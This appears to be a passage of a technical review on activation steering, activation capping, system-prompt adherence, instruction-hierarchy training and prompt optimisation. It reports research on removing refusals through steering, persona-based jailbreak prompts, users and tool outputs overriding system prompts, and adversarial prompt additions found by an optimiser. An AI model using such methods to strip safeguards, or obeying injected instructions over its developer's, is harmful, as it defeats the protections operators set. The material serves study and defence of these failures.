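Limiting the loss of measured abilities does not prevent losses in others. Raj tested the settings from the 3-point budget on two benchmarks that he had not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points. He used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a drop, so the average is more reliable than any single result. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) rose by 6.6%. It rose more when the push was larger relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82).

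*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, found much less harm to reasoning, with scores moving by under 2% on average. Differences in method help reconcile the two results. The main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* are multiple-choice, so the model only has to give a short answer. A GSM8K solution is many tokens long, steering affects every token, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. Siu and colleagues also excluded settings that noticeably changed the model's output on ordinary instructions.

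The damage also depends on how the developer finds the vector. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Difference-in-means vectors left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, while vectors from principal component analysis lowered it by 14 points. Ding and colleagues chose steering strengths mainly for their effect on behaviour, so weaker steering might have avoided much of that loss.

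Another remedy is to edit less of each activation. Feng and colleagues, who edit at most 100 dimensions, compared their method with others on five commonsense and maths tasks:

| Average accuracy | Unsteered | Difference-in-means vector | Selected dimensions (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 83.2% |

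Much of the improvement depends on which dimensions are steered. On Gemma 2, choosing them at random gave 79.1%, barely better than no steering. On one set of maths problems, the difference-in-means vector slightly lowered Llama 2's score, from 36.0% to 34.3%, while the selective method slightly raised it.

However, Feng and colleagues were steering towards all of these tasks. Their results show that a small edit can work better on its target, but not that it does less harm elsewhere, which is the usual reason for wanting one. Running the selective method through Raj's protocol would test this directly.

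### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also had the steered models write full answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. An LLM judge rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Unsteered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
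| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and reduce. Steering could make the models refuse less but not more, and steering against hallucination, if anything, slightly increased it.

The hallucination result is odd because the same vectors had moved the models the right way in seven of eight cases on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA. For hallucination, then, changing the format seems to be a bigger obstacle than changing the subject. Changing the subject still weakened the sycophancy vectors that Raj built from questions about language-technology research and tested on politics, and vice versa. Among the cases that had clearly worked on their own subject, the median case kept a little under half of its effect on the other subject.

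When writing free text, Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish its answer within 4,096 tokens, a problem that multiple choice can't reveal. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucinating. He removed those prompts for that model before the judge scored anything, so the table leaves out the most obvious breakdowns.

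### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can produce an average gain of 12 points and still backfire on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that it backfired on roughly a third of inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found about the same share for Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using 36 sets of two-option questions, with each set about a different behaviour.

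For each question, they take the model's score (logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtract its score for the other answer:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

Steering fails on a question if it lowers $m$. The share of failures ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. At 50%, knowing that the developer has applied the vector tells us nothing about which way a given question will move. (A lower $m$ doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, and some of these shifts may be tiny.)

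Raj's correlation of 0.945 is consistent with this because he compared averages over dozens or hundreds of questions. An average can be very repeatable even when a third of the individual effects have the wrong sign.

Rewording the training examples didn't help much. Braun and colleagues built vectors in seven ways, with and without instructions, worked examples and the answer already filled in. All seven had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best. Yet vectors built from the same questions could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

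The behaviour itself made more difference, and the geometry of the activations suggests why. Suppose three pairs of examples give the activation differences $(4,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The steering vector is their average, $(2,1)$, which suits the first two pairs. For the third, the dot product is

$$(-1,1)\cdot(2,1) = -1$$

so adding the vector moves the activation away from the behaviour, at least as the model represents it on that input. If a model represents a behaviour differently from one question to the next, no single vector can suit all of them.

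Braun and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that these correlations are statistically significant. Steering also tended to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer lay farther apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread. When the two groups overlap, a push that moves one input from the first group to the second may have little effect on another.

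Both measures use only the activations that the developer has already collected to build the vector, so the developer can spot an unpromising behaviour before steering anything. The evidence is only correlational and comes from one old model and one method.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* only partly confirms the problem on more models. Ding and colleagues fix one steering strength for each method and run three tests. The first checks whether steering works on normal questions, and the second checks whether it keeps the loss on ability benchmarks within 2 points. The third checks whether the behaviour stays at 80% or more of its normal level when they change the prompt, for example by adding a role for the model to play, relabelling the options from letters to numbers, or encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

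For refusal, all eight reported combinations of model and method failed the first of the three tests. Passing it required, among other things, an average probability of at least 0.70 for the target answer and a gain of at least 0.15, and no combination met both requirements. This is good evidence that the effects are modest, but lower thresholds would have given a different number of failures.

The third test is harder to interpret. Under Base64, scores for nearly every combination fell to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Small models may have been unable to read the questions. Only Gemma-7B with a difference-in-means vector passed. Its score also fell, to 0.48, but it passed because that was 83% of its normal score of just 0.58.

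The milder changes are more informative. On Llama 2 7B, one method's score for hallucination fell from 0.83 to 0.68 when the options changed from letters to numbers. Adding a role raised the refusal score on Llama 2 13B from 0.75 to 0.86, but a role prompt can change how often a model refuses even without steering. Ding and colleagues show that steered behaviour depends on the format of the prompt, but they don't count how many inputs move the wrong way, so the evidence for the one-third figure still comes mainly from Tan and Braun.

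### Effects on other behaviours

In an early study from 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic turned features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that moderate strengths left the model's abilities mostly intact, but adjusting a feature for one kind of bias could unintentionally change another kind. Later studies cover far more behaviours.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and the study counts side effects only from those.

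For each working vector, the study finds the widest range of strengths at which the text remains coherent. It then generates four responses at each of five strengths for 96 prompts, which range from coding requests to emotional and borderline harmful ones. An LLM judge scores every response on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, the study fits a straight line to the score for behaviour $j$ as the strength of behaviour $i$ rises. The average slope is one entry in the cross-effect matrix:

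$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

A positive entry means that steering $i$ strengthens $j$. Multiplying an entry by the width of the range of steering strengths gives the total change in score. Filling in the matrix took about 128,000 responses per model.

Between 33% and 50% of pairs showed a statistically detectable effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. The side effects overlap heavily, and a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. In this pattern, some vectors make the model explain more and take more initiative, while others make it terse. Length alone explains at most 19% of the effects.

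Some pairs of behaviours affect each other in opposite ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour detectably changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This can happen because the vector that produces a behaviour is different from the pattern by which we recognise it. Let $v_A$ be the steering vector for behaviour A, and let $r_A$ be a probe that detects A in a later layer. Suppose

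$$v_A = (1,0),\quad r_A = (1,-1),\qquad v_B = (0,1),\quad r_B = (1,1)$$

and suppose for simplicity that the layers in between change nothing. Each vector strengthens its own behaviour, since $v_A \cdot r_A$ and $v_B \cdot r_B$ both equal 1. But steering A strengthens B ($v_A \cdot r_B = 1$), while steering B weakens A ($v_B \cdot r_A = -1$). The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so comparing them directly would suggest no side effects at all.

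Developers often compare steering vectors to predict side effects, but this works poorly. Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of the measure explained 23%. A vector's closeness to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal either. Raj found a similarly weak relationship between the similarity of two vectors and their effects on each other's behaviours (a rank correlation of 0.29).

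The study's own forecast follows the logic of the example. It learns a matrix $W$ that predicts how activations change between the steered layer and a later one, and then calculates

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

Both $W$ and the probes come from unsteered text, so the forecast can be made without steering the model. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement with different prompts gave a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so there is a lot left to predict. The forecast is more reliable on whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

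The forecast is worse at picking out the largest effects. Knowing which behaviours are generally easy to disturb helps more with that, but learning this requires steering the model. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests. The scores also depend on the judge. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

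*SteeringSafety* looks at behaviours where side effects could do more harm. Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects across nine areas of safety. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. The worst drop in a social behaviour was 76%, and accuracy on simple moral questions fell by as much as 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another.

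Removing refusals is an attack on the model's safeguards, so it isn't surprising that other safeguards weakened too. The hallucination results are more worrying for an ordinary developer. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes contradicts the text it has been given, and steering it to stop made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues tested two remedies for this kind of damage. The first was a filter on which layers and steering strengths could be used. They compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions and discarded any setting where the average difference (the KL divergence) exceeded 0.1. Without the filter, steering worked better on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled.

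The second remedy is a gate that applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For bias it worked badly, because the test questions were too similar to ordinary instructions and the gate applied the vector to both. It also failed to prevent the damage to Llama-3.1-8B. A gate doesn't reduce side effects on prompts that need steering.

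### Capping activations

Activation capping applies the same idea to the activation itself, editing it only when it leaves a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual role. They had models play 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted that average from the ordinary assistant's average activation to get a direction $v$, the assistant axis. Models drifted away from the assistant end of this axis when they talked with emotionally vulnerable users or discussed their own nature, and they were more likely to give harmful answers when far from that end.

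The cap sets a floor $\tau$ on how far an activation must lie along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\left(h^\top v - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

With $v = (1,0)$ and a floor of 2, an activation of $(0.5,\,1)$ becomes $(2,\,1)$, while $(3,\,1)$ stays the same. Ordinary addition would shift both activations.

Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, both much larger than the models in most steering studies. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time across the models in the study, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size.

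They seem to have chosen the layers and the floor using the same tests on which they report these results, so performance on new tests could be somewhat worse. Capping probably also makes small changes to many normal responses, because they set the floor at the 25th percentile of a large sample that included many responses in character, and the ordinary assistant's average response lies close to that floor.

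The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined the same layers of Qwen3-32B and found that floors set using English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary activations in some language lie below the English floor, the cap will keep raising them even when nothing is wrong. A developer would need to set the floor separately for each language and check again whether the model has lost any ability.

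## How does a system prompt control a model, and when does it lose its hold?

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. It gives the system prompt extra weight only because it was trained to. It follows the system prompt less reliably when the prompt contains many rules, when the user asks for something that conflicts with them, and when the conversation runs long.

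### One sequence for everything

Software builds the sequence with a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts special tokens around each message to show who wrote it. For the hiker, the sequence would start with a marker for the system message and the instruction to correct factual errors. The claim about moss would follow between markers of its own, and a last marker would show that the assistant's reply comes next. If the hiker argues back, the software adds the reply and the new message to the end. Before its $i$-th reply, the model's input is therefore

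$$[\,s,\ a_1,\ b_1,\ \ldots,\ a_{i-1},\ b_{i-1},\ a_i\,]$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $a$ stands for the user's messages and $b$ for the model's replies. The notation comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. The system prompt normally appears once, at the start, while everything after it keeps growing.

The chat template published for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation without marking it as a system prompt. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that obeying system prompts was not a priority for R1's developer. R1 did poorly on many of their tests.

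The instructions influence the reply through attention. When the model is working on token $t$, each attention head gives every token $j$ up to that point a weight:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_k h_j)^\top (W_q h_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

It then adds up $\alpha_{t,j}W_v h_j$ over those tokens. The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned, and $d$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. The formula has no term for who wrote a token. If a head gives more weight to the developer's text, that is because training shaped the matrices and activations that way.

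### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 most models had learned to follow instructions but not to rank them, so a model could follow a command hidden in a web page as readily as one from the developer. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then text from tools such as web search.

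Their training data includes both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, an LLM writes a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and splits it into pieces. The researchers place the pieces at different levels and train the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the conflicting examples, a system message might forbid legal advice while the user tries to trick the model into giving some. The model learns to answer as if the user's message were not there, or to refuse if it can't proceed otherwise. Without the compatible examples, the model could learn to follow the developer's rules by ignoring every user.

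This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on the main tests, and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues left out of the training data. The model kept its general abilities, but it refused more often on two sets of harmless messages designed to resemble attacks. Describing the order of priority in the system prompt, without training the model to follow it, worked much less well.

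OpenAI has since extended the order to four levels: system, developer, user and tool. (The system level now belongs to the company that provides the model, and the developer building an application writes at the second level.) Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with the set of all possible responses, $R_0$, and go down the levels. If $A_i$ is the set of responses that level $i$ would accept, then

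$$R_i = R_{i-1}\cap A_i \ \text{ if any response is in both sets, and } \ R_i = R_{i-1} \ \text{ if none is.}$$

Suppose the developer requires English and the user asks for an answer in French of under 50 words. Taken literally, the formula discards both of the user's requests, because together they are incompatible with English. But in their written explanation, Guo and colleagues say that the model should ignore the *conflicting* instructions, which would give a short answer in English, surely what a developer would want.

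Training on such conflicts is hard because an LLM judge can misjudge a subtle conflict, and a model can learn a shortcut such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore use tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as always producing valid JSON (a data format). They also include harmless requests that look forbidden, and count refusing them as a failure. A second model writes the conflicting messages. It tests each one on the model in training and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves.

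After reinforcement learning on these tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to its replies rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores on hard science and maths questions barely changed, but the share of ordinary chat requests on which it beat an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, but losses of that size would matter for a chat product.

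More recent work varies the training data and the number of priority levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) uses five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains a model to treat the higher-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority one as data for that function to process. The training examples don't resemble typical use, but training on them significantly improved adherence in realistic settings.

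### Many rules, and users who want something else

A model can fail to follow a system prompt because it contains too many rules. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring specific text under a particular condition. The user's messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. All five models handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules neared 20. The models included GPT-4o and two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

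A long list of rules would be hard to follow in full even if the rules didn't interfere with each other. A model that independently followed each of 20 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them only 36% of the time. Real prompts usually have fewer rules. Those that Mu and colleagues collected from two public libraries of custom chatbots contained 5.1 checkable rules on average.

They also built a more realistic benchmark, RealGuardrails, from 14 of those prompts. In some of its handwritten cases, the user's request plainly conflicts with the system prompt, as when a user asks a sales-email assistant to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. Its distractor cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to test whether the model still follows its system prompt. A third test, System-IFEval, puts precise requirements in the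 system prompt and a compatible task in the user's message. Guo and colleagues later ran the same three tests.

| Model | Handwritten cases | Distractors | System-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 55% | 78% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 62% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training by Mu and colleagues | 67% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82% | 88% | 92% |
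| GPT-5-Mini, with extra training by Guo and colleagues | 89% | 95% | 96% |

The last two rows come from a different team, which may have graded the answers differently, so small gaps between the halves of the table mean little. Within each half, training on system prompts clearly helps. An 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o on all three tests after extra training on realistic prompts and on pairs of good and bad replies.

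Models often disobey the system prompt when the user directly contradicts it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 prompts in which the system message set one formatting rule and the user set its opposite, such as at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. With only one rule present, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the worst model (Qwen2.5-7B) obeyed the system message in 9.6% of responses on average, and the best (GPT-4o mini) in 45.8%. Llama 3.1 70B obeyed it in 16%, so size didn't guarantee obedience. The models rarely mentioned the contradiction.

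These figures probably overstate the problem a little. A developer who asks for ten sentences may only be setting a default, and a model that shortens its answer for a user in a hurry is arguably behaving well. But when Geng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message, no model obeyed the constraint more than 64% of the time.

In a further experiment that helps explain the failures, Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models which should take priority. On the simple prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rate rose from 14% to 76%, and GPT-4o's from 47% to 71%. Putting this guidance in the user's message worked at least as well. So the models could often follow an explicit ranking, but they were bad at inferring one from whether a rule was in the system or user message. All six models also favoured lowercase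 over capitals, whichever rule had priority.

Newer models do better, though nobody seems to have rerun this exact test on them. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, including conflicts over banned topics, secret data and forbidden tools. When the user contradicted the system prompt, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When a tool's output contradicted the user, they followed the user only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, depending on the configuration. In conflicts with users, models were worst at respecting limits on which tools they could call, where a violation can do more harm than saying something forbidden.

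Each of these conflicts involves only one user message. Images can also make obedience worse. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that read both text and images. When the user's input conflicted with the system message, Qwen3-VL-8B's compliance score fell to 17.3, and models that ranked higher on other tests of obedience lost their lead.

People also try deliberately to talk models out of their instructions, and training makes such attempts less successful without stopping them all.

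### Drift over a long conversation

A model may follow its system prompt perfectly in its first reply but no longer follow it by the eighth. To measure this drift, Li and colleagues gave two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts and had them talk to each other. One might be told always to answer in French and the other to be joyful. They used 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

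At each round, the researchers went back and replaced the message to the chatbot under test with a preset question, such as what it would do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The preset question never became part of the conversation, so the measurement couldn't affect later rounds.

LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds, averaged across 200 conversations. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the way that chatbot wrote. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence to its instructions still fell by about 10%.

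Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt loses its hold because the model pays less attention to it as the conversation grows. Let $\pi(t)$ be the total attention weight that a head gives to the system prompt's tokens when the model is working on token $t$. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 20% of it in a 500-token conversation and 5% in a 2,000-token one. In a head they examined in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, the prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

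Li and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified model that has attention but no MLP steps. Under certain assumptions about the matrices, every token the model generates stays close to the narrow cone of directions occupied by the system prompt's tokens. The user's tokens can point in any direction, so they widen the cone and leave the system prompt with a smaller part of it. The simplified model offers an explanation for the plateaus and drops, but it doesn't describe how tokens spread out inside the cone. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown only that drift and falling attention happen together.

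Their remedy, split-softmax, forces the model to pay more attention to the prompt. It replaces the prompt's share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks everything else to fit:

$$\alpha'_{t,j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the prompt has 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share becomes $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20%. Each prompt token gets five times as much weight, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight. A smaller $k$ raises the prompt's share more, and $k=1$ changes nothing. The method needs no training but does require access to the model's internals.

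The more Li and colleagues strengthened the system prompt's influence, the further the model's accuracy fell on MMLU, a test of general ability, so they compared methods at equal losses of accuracy. For a given loss, split-softmax kept the model at least as stable as the alternatives did. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better late in the conversation and less well early on, and it used up much of the context window. To save computing, they ran this comparison on only five system prompts.

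The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that falling attention causes drift, because turning up attention to a prompt would probably make the model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift. Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax on their own tests, including versions of the method that changed only some middle layers, and saw little improvement. Those tests are about conflicts and distractions more than slow drift, so both results can be right.

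Another of the alternatives, classifier-free guidance, did better there. It runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid s) - \log p(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, and software rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to 1.5 makes the prompt's effect 50% larger. $\gamma$ therefore works somewhat like the strength setting of a steering vector, but the model has to run twice for each token. With Llama 3.1 8B, guidance raised the score on RealGuardrails distractors from 62% to 79%, though Mu and colleagues picked the best settings for each test. Guidance added little once they had trained the model to obey system prompts. Li and colleagues found that guidance worked very well in the first round but that its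 effect then faded.

Newer models still drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell systematically as conversations grew longer, across several model architectures. Conversations have also become much longer. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether coding assistants keep their persona, uses a real session with 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, far longer than eight rounds.

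But length can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues saw models with no system prompt drift from the assistant role in emotional and philosophical conversations, so falling attention to a system prompt can't have been the cause. The same models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and writing. Subject matter evidently also affects drift, so a developer whose chatbot counsels distressed users shouldn't rely on drift tests that use coding tasks.

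### Searching for a better prompt

Most developers improve a system prompt by hand, reading bad replies and adding instructions. Prompt optimisers automate this. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses an LLM to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and splits the training examples into two sets, one for finding improvements and one for comparing prompts. It then repeats these steps:

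1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the model on a few examples from the first set.
2. Give another model the prompt, the full record of each attempt, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Have that model diagnose the failures and write a new prompt.
4. Test the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, add it to the pool and run it on the whole second set.

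When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

The choice of prompt in the first step matters because an optimiser that always develops the one with the best average can use its whole budget refining one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that got the top score on at least one example, apart from any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere. It picks among these at random, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt that is mediocre overall but solves one hard problem can therefore still contribute to later prompts. On four tasks, this rule raised scores by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best average.

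Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO got 24,000 attempts (rollouts) per task, while GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
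| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks, most clearly on the two that involve searching through documents. In those two tasks, a good prompt can describe a strategy, such as searching for what the first document left out, that would have to be found by chance in reinforcement learning. GRPO did better on the competition maths task, AIME-2025, but that has only 30 problems, so its lead is about two problems.

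The headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts, but that prompt was less than 2 points better than the starting one, and GRPO had made the model slightly worse. Over all six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO. GRPO's training also stopped at 24,000 attempts, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects train with it for up to hundreds of thousands, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. The result is still good news for developers who can't run that much training or can't change the weights at all.

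A good prompt written for one model can also work on another. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A steering vector or a LoRA works only on the model it was made for. The prompt optimisation tests mostly measure accuracy, however, and they don't show that an optimiser would be equally good at making a model less sycophantic.

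### What else a prompt changes

Developers often begin a system prompt by telling the model it is an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this on six models and found that it helps with some tasks and hurts others. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of 10, a detailed expert persona raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology questions. It lowered them by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for maths. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, every version of the persona reduced accuracy in all four subject areas, though the shortest version reduced it least.

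The paper's explanation is that personas help with skills models learn from instruction training but interfere with knowledge the models learned earlier from ordinary text. The division isn't exact, since science questions need knowledge too. In practice, telling a model that it is an expert programmer may make it worse at programming.

Even irrelevant sentences in a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and used it to search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with the normal instructions, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the time, the model copied the placeholder from its answer-format instructions instead of filling in its final answer, so its maths probably hadn't become much worse. Ordinary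 clutter is unlikely to be as harmful, since an optimiser had to search for this combination. But a developer who reworded a prompt and checked only its tone would have missed the failure.

Some unplanned effects of system prompts are welcome. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unwanted habits learned from patterns in their training data. With Anthropic's published system prompts, the search found far fewer habits, and those it found were harder to reproduce. The prompts did not eliminate the habits, and because a prompt does not change the weights, they return when the model runs without it.

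## How is a model trained to pursue a goal across a conversation?

Ordinary RLHF scores one reply at a time, so it does little to reward a model for finding out what the user wants.

If a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words and gives no further details, a model can guess the details and write the code at once, or it can ask about them first. A judge who sees only this one reply will tend to prefer the code, because it looks helpful and a question contains no answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to such a request. A judge scoring immediate helpfulness preferred the guessed code, but that code dropped common words the user wanted to keep, and the program was still wrong at the end of the conversation. The model that asked first ended up with a program that passed every test.

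According to Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, the general problem is that the best reply often depends on something only the user knows, such as their budget. A model trained on single replies learns to make its best guess instead of asking. Asking increases the reward only if the reward also covers the later replies that the user's answer improves.

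### Conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe problems in which an action pays off later, the Markov decision process. For a conversation, its parts are:

- the state $s$, which is the conversation so far plus any description of the task
- the action $a$, which is what the model says next
- the transition to a new state, which happens when the other speaker replies
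- the reward $r$, often zero until the end and then 1 for success or 0 for failure
- the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Training looks for the policy (the model's probabilities for what to say in each state) with the highest expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Some researchers treat a whole utterance as one action, while Hong and colleagues treat each token as an action. In their setup, the user's reply arrives when the model finishes its message.

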